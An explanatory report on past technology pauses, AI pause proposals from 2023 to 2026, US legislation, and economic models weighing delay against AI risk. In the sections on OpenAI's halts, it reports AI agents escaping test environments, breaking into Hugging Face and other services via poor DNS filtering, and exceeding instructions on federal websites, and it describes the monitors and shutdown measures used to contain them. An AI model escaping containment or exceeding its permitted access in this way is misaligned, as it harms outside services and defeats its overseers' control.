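Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, although biotechnology companies expected to profit in Europe. No law required this halt, but in June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the EU approved a type of sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

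The halt ended much as its sponsors had said it would, but GM farming never caught on in Europe. European farmers plant roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all of it a type of maize the EU approved before the halt, while American farmers plant over 70 million. National bans and wary supermarkets explain more of this gap than the six-year halt. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals, so much of the GM farming it refused takes place in the Americas instead.

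The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted far longer. In 1964 the government flew fighter jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react to sonic booms, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a ban in 1970 and imposed it in April 1973. The ban restricted speed rather than noise, so it would have applied even to a quiet supersonic aircraft, and manufacturers had little reason to develop one.

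It is less clear that the ban ended supersonic travel. Congress had stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde in January 1973. They may have expected the ban, but Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. Over the Atlantic, where it could legally fly at full speed, only British Airways and Air France ran regular services, and they stopped in 2003. The ban probably did more harm later, by discouraging research on quieter designs. In January 2025 a Boom Supersonic test aircraft broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. That June President Trump ordered the aviation agency to replace the ban with a noise limit.

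### Maas's catalogue of untaken paths

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected many more possible examples. Maas describes a working list of about 160 candidate cases, including restraint that one actor chose alone, restraint that several agreed on and restraint that outsiders imposed. He says that many of them need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, he sorts the delays by their apparent cause:

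| Apparent cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers got the flying shuttle only in 1733, after some 5,000 years of weaving |
| Uncertainty about the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them |
| Local culture | American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century |
| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years |
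| Political infighting | Rivalries delayed India's nuclear weapons programme |
| Earlier technical choices | Computer hardware suited to other methods may have held back neural networks for decades |

He lists deliberate refusals separately. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Edward Teller designed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

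Maas argues that such a list is likely to be too short, because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built, while the ones they rejected end up in footnotes or leave no record. Even when historians know about a rejected project, they may assume it could never have worked. This selection effect could be large. Suppose governments considered 100 dangerous but useful technologies, built 70 and gave up 30 because of the danger. If the records preserve 63 of the 70 but only 6 of the 30, restraint will appear in 6 of 69 cases, or 9 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

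It is just as easy to overstate the rate. Including 24 projects that governments dropped because they were too expensive would raise it to 30 of 93, or 32 percent. Several of Maas's examples have this problem. The United States put a belt of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to carry radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the American military stopped trying to make rain over Vietnam in 1972, five years before the treaty against it, and the method had never been reliable.

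The electric car is the weakest example. Electric cars made up more than a third of American production in 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to tour the countryside. Advertisers did present electric cars as suitable for women. But by 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750 and a petrol car about $650. Drivers who wanted to tour also had a practical reason to choose petrol, because most electric cars could travel only a few dozen miles on a charge and few farms had electricity. Prejudice may have put off some buyers, and with more sales manufacturers might have improved the batteries sooner. But prejudice probably mattered less than a price nearly three times as high.

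Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted guns but did not ban them. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family took power in 1603, the shoguns licensed gunsmiths and limited who could own a gun. But lords kept their arsenals, and villagers used guns to hunt and to drive wild boar from their fields. Demand fell mainly because the civil wars had ended and few foreign enemies threatened Japan. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese rearmed quickly. The shoguns slowed the improvement of guns for over two centuries, but this was probably possible only because no rival forced them to keep up.

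Maas's best evidence is the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, since several had the money and skill to continue. But some of them gave up the bomb under American pressure or in return for American protection. Sandberg adds a case in which cost and performance seem to have mattered less. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Most have kept to the agreement, although they have developed lasers that dazzle.

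### Conditions that favour restraint

Maas finds that actors were more likely to hold back on their own when a technology needed long development and offered no profitable uses along the way. Restraint was also more likely when a single institution controlled the work, because one decision could end it, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and many firms in several countries are doing so. AI comes closest to meeting the last condition, public dislike, and Korzekwa thought in 2023 that the public was ready to support concrete limits.

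Sandberg similarly concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can make and enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the American government found in the 1990s when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption. Frontier AI is in between, because developers need enormous data centres to train a model but can copy the finished model like any other file. Korzekwa points out that inspectors would soon notice an illegal nuclear power plant, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

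## Proposals to pause AI and what came of them

Since March 2023, campaigners have been asking AI companies to stop work on their most capable models. No government has ordered a stop, and rival companies have never agreed on one. But in 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, twice halted part of its training after its models got out of their test environments. By then the heads of several leading companies were asking for rules that would slow all of them down.

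### The six-month letter of 2023

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or have products already on sale withdrawn.

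More than 33,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have changed little there at first. It would have affected Google, which announced in May that it was training a new model called Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

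Nobody could enforce the pause, and most signatories were not doing the work they wanted stopped, unlike the biologists who called for the 1974 pause. The limit was also hard to apply because developers can't be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it.

The signatories quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" the leading developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. They replied that this point had arrived.

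### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

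The signatories called the proposal a prohibition, but its exit condition made it a pause with no fixed length. As with the 2015 declaration on edited embryos, nobody was responsible for deciding when the conditions had been met. The proposal would probably not have stopped any training run in 2025, because no company was yet close enough to superintelligence for the rule to apply clearly.

Senator Bernie Sanders later took up the idea in Congress. In September 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposed ban, or on two other AI bills from Kennedy and Josh Hawley.

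### The companies' own calls in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said its Claude models now wrote more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight.

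On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees' central request was for the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last.

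OpenAI endorsed the statement. In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI had used almost the same words before the 2023 letter.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui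 (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might struggle to agree.

Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 10 and both continuing to race at 4. A company that races while its rival slows down gets 12, and the one that slows down alone gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 instead of 10. A rule that binds both companies would solve the problem, which helps explain why executives who kept racing also asked for regulation.

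### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the September essay into an outline for legislation. He listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

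The most specific proposal was to require companies by law to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that building the next model takes 240 days with the old model's help. During the wait, researchers carry on at the old speed, and afterwards they do the remaining work at the new one. If the new model would cut the whole job to N days, a wait of w days gives a total of

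w + (1 − w/240) × N

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| Ten times as fast | 24 days | 37 days | 78 days | 105 days |

A 90-day wait adds about a third to the time in the first row and more than quadruples it in the second. The rule would therefore have little effect on ordinary progress but greatly slow a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one. It depends on inspectors being able to tell whether staff are secretly using the new model.

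Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The charge fits audits and risk assessments best, because these cost a small company more in proportion to its income. It fits the waiting period less well, because the company with the strongest model gives up the most by leaving it unused.

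Other critics thought the companies were asking for too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's account of the commercial race but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft somewhat supports Sacks's suspicion, although the outline Amodei published in November was more demanding.

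At about the same time, OpenAI proposed a series of shared thresholds. Under the proposal, made by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the two wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but they did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

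### What Congress has passed

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law that would let the government slow frontier AI. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models.

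- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names six sponsors from both parties for the first version, introduced on 23 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that it allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its release, and overrode some new state laws. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.
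- The MONITOR Act would bring in prior licensing for the release of advanced models.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

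The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal pause, but it is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of its other powers would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those powers would begin in July 2028.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both acts with an earlier federal draft.

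The federal government has also acted without a new law. Axios describes the Trump administration as an industry gatekeeper since the disclosure about Mythos, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make its current approach permanent. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But controls on releases restrict deployment, and companies can still keep training models. Trump has refused to go further, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

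| Proposal | Scope | Length | Enforcer | Exit condition | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they failed to act | End of the period, with shared safety rules in place | No laboratory stopped |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Open-ended | Not named | Scientific agreement on safety and public support | No national ban |
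| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Not set | The US government with other countries | Not set | No international system |
| Amodei's wait, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to build the next | 60 to 90 days for each model | The US government | End of the wait | Anthropic adopted 14 days |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development | Up to the regulator | Commerce Department | Up to the regulator | Discussion draft |

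### OpenAI's first halt

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that they also got into four services that OpenAI did not name. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

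OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Other developers had made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

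OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. This usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The pause was already over when OpenAI announced it, and the company did not give its dates. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued.

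The company used the time to separate risky work from the internet and its other systems. It also extended its monitoring with detectors that checked the model's internal activity as it produced each piece of text and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

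The slowdown kept Astra from customers only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards that would allow a release. By 11 September people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

### The second halt

On 20 September an OpenAI model that was supposed to search for information inside a closed environment got out again. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) explains that the model exploited poor filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The measures from August therefore caught the problem quickly but did not prevent it.

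OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted any use of them with outside tools. It announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. ChatGPT and the service that sells access to OpenAI's models kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. Three days later, it also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

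OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to the dates in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then, it had blocked the DNS route at two separate levels and barred frontier training from the internet. It also abandoned the run in which the model had escaped, and it planned to start a new one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the new system in three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds.

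During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, had proposed a more demanding test, under which a company would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called this an aspiration, and training restarted three days later.

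### Why a company's halt is not an industry pause

OpenAI gave up some progress when it halted work, but the halts covered only its own work, and its rivals could keep going. It stopped to fix particular faults, whereas the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted time for the whole industry to agree on rules.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, as the bird flu researchers had in 2013, and did not need an outsider to agree that the laboratory was safe again. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

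Outsiders also could not easily check what was happening. OpenAI announced the first pause after it had ended and the second five days after the escape that led to it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported OpenAI's announcement that training had resumed on 23 October, about three weeks after the event. This fell well short of the "public and verifiable" pause that the 2023 letter described.

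The closest thing to a joint pause was a loose overlap between two companies' actions. After finding that its own models had broken out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused training it considered non-essential. The two companies did not agree on a scope or end date, so neither could hold the other to a commitment.

### Whether progress slowed

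The calls for a pause do not seem to have drastically slowed frontier development by September 2026, when Amodei cited its recent acceleration as a reason to slow it. He had an inside view of work at only one company and was arguing for new rules, so his account is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI later published a record of how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

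Such a record can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's halts. The August pause affected only reinforcement learning, and KSL's report on the October restart also mentions reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, so pretraining may have continued throughout. The record covers only one company, and a model's skill at predicting text may not reflect the abilities that worry people most.

The two halts lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 percent of a year. The delay to OpenAI's strongest models could be longer, because the company postponed its largest run and abandoned another. It could also be shorter if researchers spent the time preparing experiments that they ran as soon as training resumed. Anthropic's six-week delay is too recent to have had a visible effect.

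### Limits on computing power

Enforcing a pause would require a way to tell which work it forbids. Regulators have often set thresholds based on the number of operations in a training run, because large runs need many chips and a company can count the operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

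A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model after t years with only 10^26 / 6^t operations:

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
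|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |

A cap set on the day the SAFE AI Act passed would permit models equivalent to a training run almost 15 times as large by the time most of the Act's powers took effect. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the law.

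Limits on computing power could still help control AI development, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms as well as to train finished models. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would be harder to evade than a limit on each training run, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers.

Regulators could also limit capabilities directly, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. OpenAI has suggested perplexity as part of a shared measure. For this to work, companies would have to test their models on the same hidden text, because a model that had already seen the text would get a misleadingly good score. A developer would also have to stop training when the score reached the limit.

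### Leakage through open-weight models

A pause that binds only a few American companies could move AI development elsewhere. This would most likely happen through open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can run or modify because their developers publish the model files. How much a pause would achieve depends partly on how far these models lag behind the best closed models, whose files are private.

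If the best open model were three months behind and the closed laboratories stopped for six months, its developer would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end. With a lag of a year, it would still be six months behind. Both results assume that the open developer would keep up its earlier speed, which is doubtful. Developers of open models can copy some abilities through distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Willison reports that Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", so Anthropic at least thinks the copying matters. The lag is also hard to measure, because the leading laboratories have unreleased models and a small gap on standard tests may hide a larger one in practical work.

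Chips can also be diverted. In early December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion.

An effective pause would therefore probably need China's agreement. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither government has promised to limit AI development.

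## How economists weigh delay against risk

Even a pause that every country respected would delay whatever good AI can do. Since 2023, several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to work out when a lower risk of disaster justifies the delay. Their answers range from launching immediately to spreading adoption over almost 60 years, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

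### A break-even rule

A simplified rule illustrates the trade. Suppose that AI adds g to the yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. A delay of T years then leaves consumption about gT lower in every later year. Suppose also that people value a year of life as much as v years of average consumption. If the delay lowers the chance of losing everything by D, it saves a share D of every later year, which is worth D × v. Delay pays when

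D > gT / v

With v at 5, the delay has to lower the risk by more than these amounts:

| Growth that AI adds | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| 10% a year | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |

To be worthwhile, a two-year delay has to cut a 10 percent chance of losing everything to about 9.2 percent in the first row and 6 percent in the second.

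The rule leaves a lot out. The table shows what happens when each of its assumptions fails.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The economy never makes up the lost growth | If AI's boost lasts 20 years whenever it starts, the delayed economy catches up in the end. If people also count each year for 2 percent less than the one before, the threshold falls by about two-thirds |
| v stays the same | People value a year of life more highly as they get richer, so the threshold falls |
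| AI affects only consumption | If AI would also cure diseases, delay costs lives as well as money, and the threshold rises |
| The disaster would kill everyone | Delay prevents less harm if some people would survive, so the threshold rises |
| The pause creates no new danger | If an overhang or leakage makes AI more dangerous, no delay pays |

Past cases are little help in putting numbers on the tradeoff between delay and risk, because the estimates for Italian censorship and American nuclear power both depend on uncertain assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

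### How much risk is worth taking

The rule is a rearranged version of a condition from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by g for each year it runs, with a chance δ each year of killing everyone. A society should keep running it until

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. The size of the population and the discount rate, which is the rate at which people count later years for less, both drop out because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. Jones starts v at 6. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, which comes to around $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000.

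The answer then depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, which Jones describes with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, consumption can't raise wellbeing above a fixed limit. Economists use both assumptions, though Jones finds the second more plausible.

If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. When γ is 1, v is 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times as rich as today. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when they are 57 percent richer.

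| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures, yet doubling the risk changes the result in the first row from 40 years of AI to none.

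In a second model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts AI. It should adopt if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if it goes well)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones works out the highest acceptable risk for several kinds of success:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
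|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve wellbeing, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. That limit doesn't apply to living longer, so halving the death rate matters far more than any amount of growth. Two economists could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about whether to go ahead, because one expects it to make people rich and the other expects it to cure cancer.

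Jones asks whether to use AI at a given level of risk, and acknowledges that waiting may be better if the risk is falling. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* in a post that added the option of pausing. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced wrong answers, and that some pauses were worthwhile once he corrected it.

### Learning by waiting

Delay is more attractive if people can use the time to learn how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it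 less likely.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

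N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what the sector would lose in that case, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. The damage is d times that output, ρ is the discount rate, and the two g's are growth rates.

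Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back. The last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, and after almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8 percent.

A technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage it could do exceeds its output. The damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

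The waits are also long partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. If the new one started 50 percent better and grew by 2.6 percent a year, the safest sectors would immediately meet the same condition for switching, and the last would meet it after about 29 years.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but that requires detailed knowledge of the possible harm. Under a cruder option, called a regulatory sandbox in the paper, firms in safer sectors can use the technology freely, while firms in the most dangerous sectors must wait.

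All of this concerns how quickly people adopt a technology. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so delaying its use does not reduce its later quality. The model therefore gives some support to keeping AI out of, say, power grids for a while, but it does not show that laboratories should stop training better models.

### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, from Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that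 are hard to assess without real use.

His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage before the second. If half the economy uses a harmful AI, the chance of discovering the damage is 50 percent.

When people can give AI up again, full use in the first period is worthwhile if

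b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0

where w is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the average result of using AI now. The last is the benefit of carrying on with it later if it proves harmless. Rearranging gives a limit of μ = (1 + w)b / (d + wb). (The manuscript of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.)

Take a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9. The best level of use in the first period is then:

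| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If there is a 28 percent chance that AI is harmful, using it for one period loses 0.12 on average. Trying it is still worthwhile, because there is a 72 percent chance that it proves harmless and brings a further 0.9, which adds about 0.65 on average. If people can't undo their adoption, a trial on part of the economy is better, because they would have to live with any harm that full adoption revealed.

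When learning comes from lab tests, by contrast, people learn nothing extra by using AI. The prospect of test results then doesn't affect early use if adoption can be reversed, but may be a reason to hold back if it can't.

Gans also finds that preparing for harm can replace learning about it. Governments that have already strengthened cybersecurity and unemployment support have less to gain from finding out early how bad the damage would be. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments instead of a pause in development.

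This argument is strong for harms that people can survive and reverse. It applies much less to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson, and Gans is mainly concerned with jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. Some uses can also be contained. The biologists who resumed work on recombinant DNA in 1975 learned from real experiments using weakened bacteria in restricted laboratories.

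Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. They recommend a speed limit that caps how far the firm may go in each period, with the regulator revising the cap as evidence comes in.

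Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows. If a firm that likes risk chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it probably has good reason to, and society also benefits from its caution. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon. The SAFE AI Act would allow a similar limit. But Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate how high the cap should be, and a cap set at the wrong level could have no effect or do a lot of damage.

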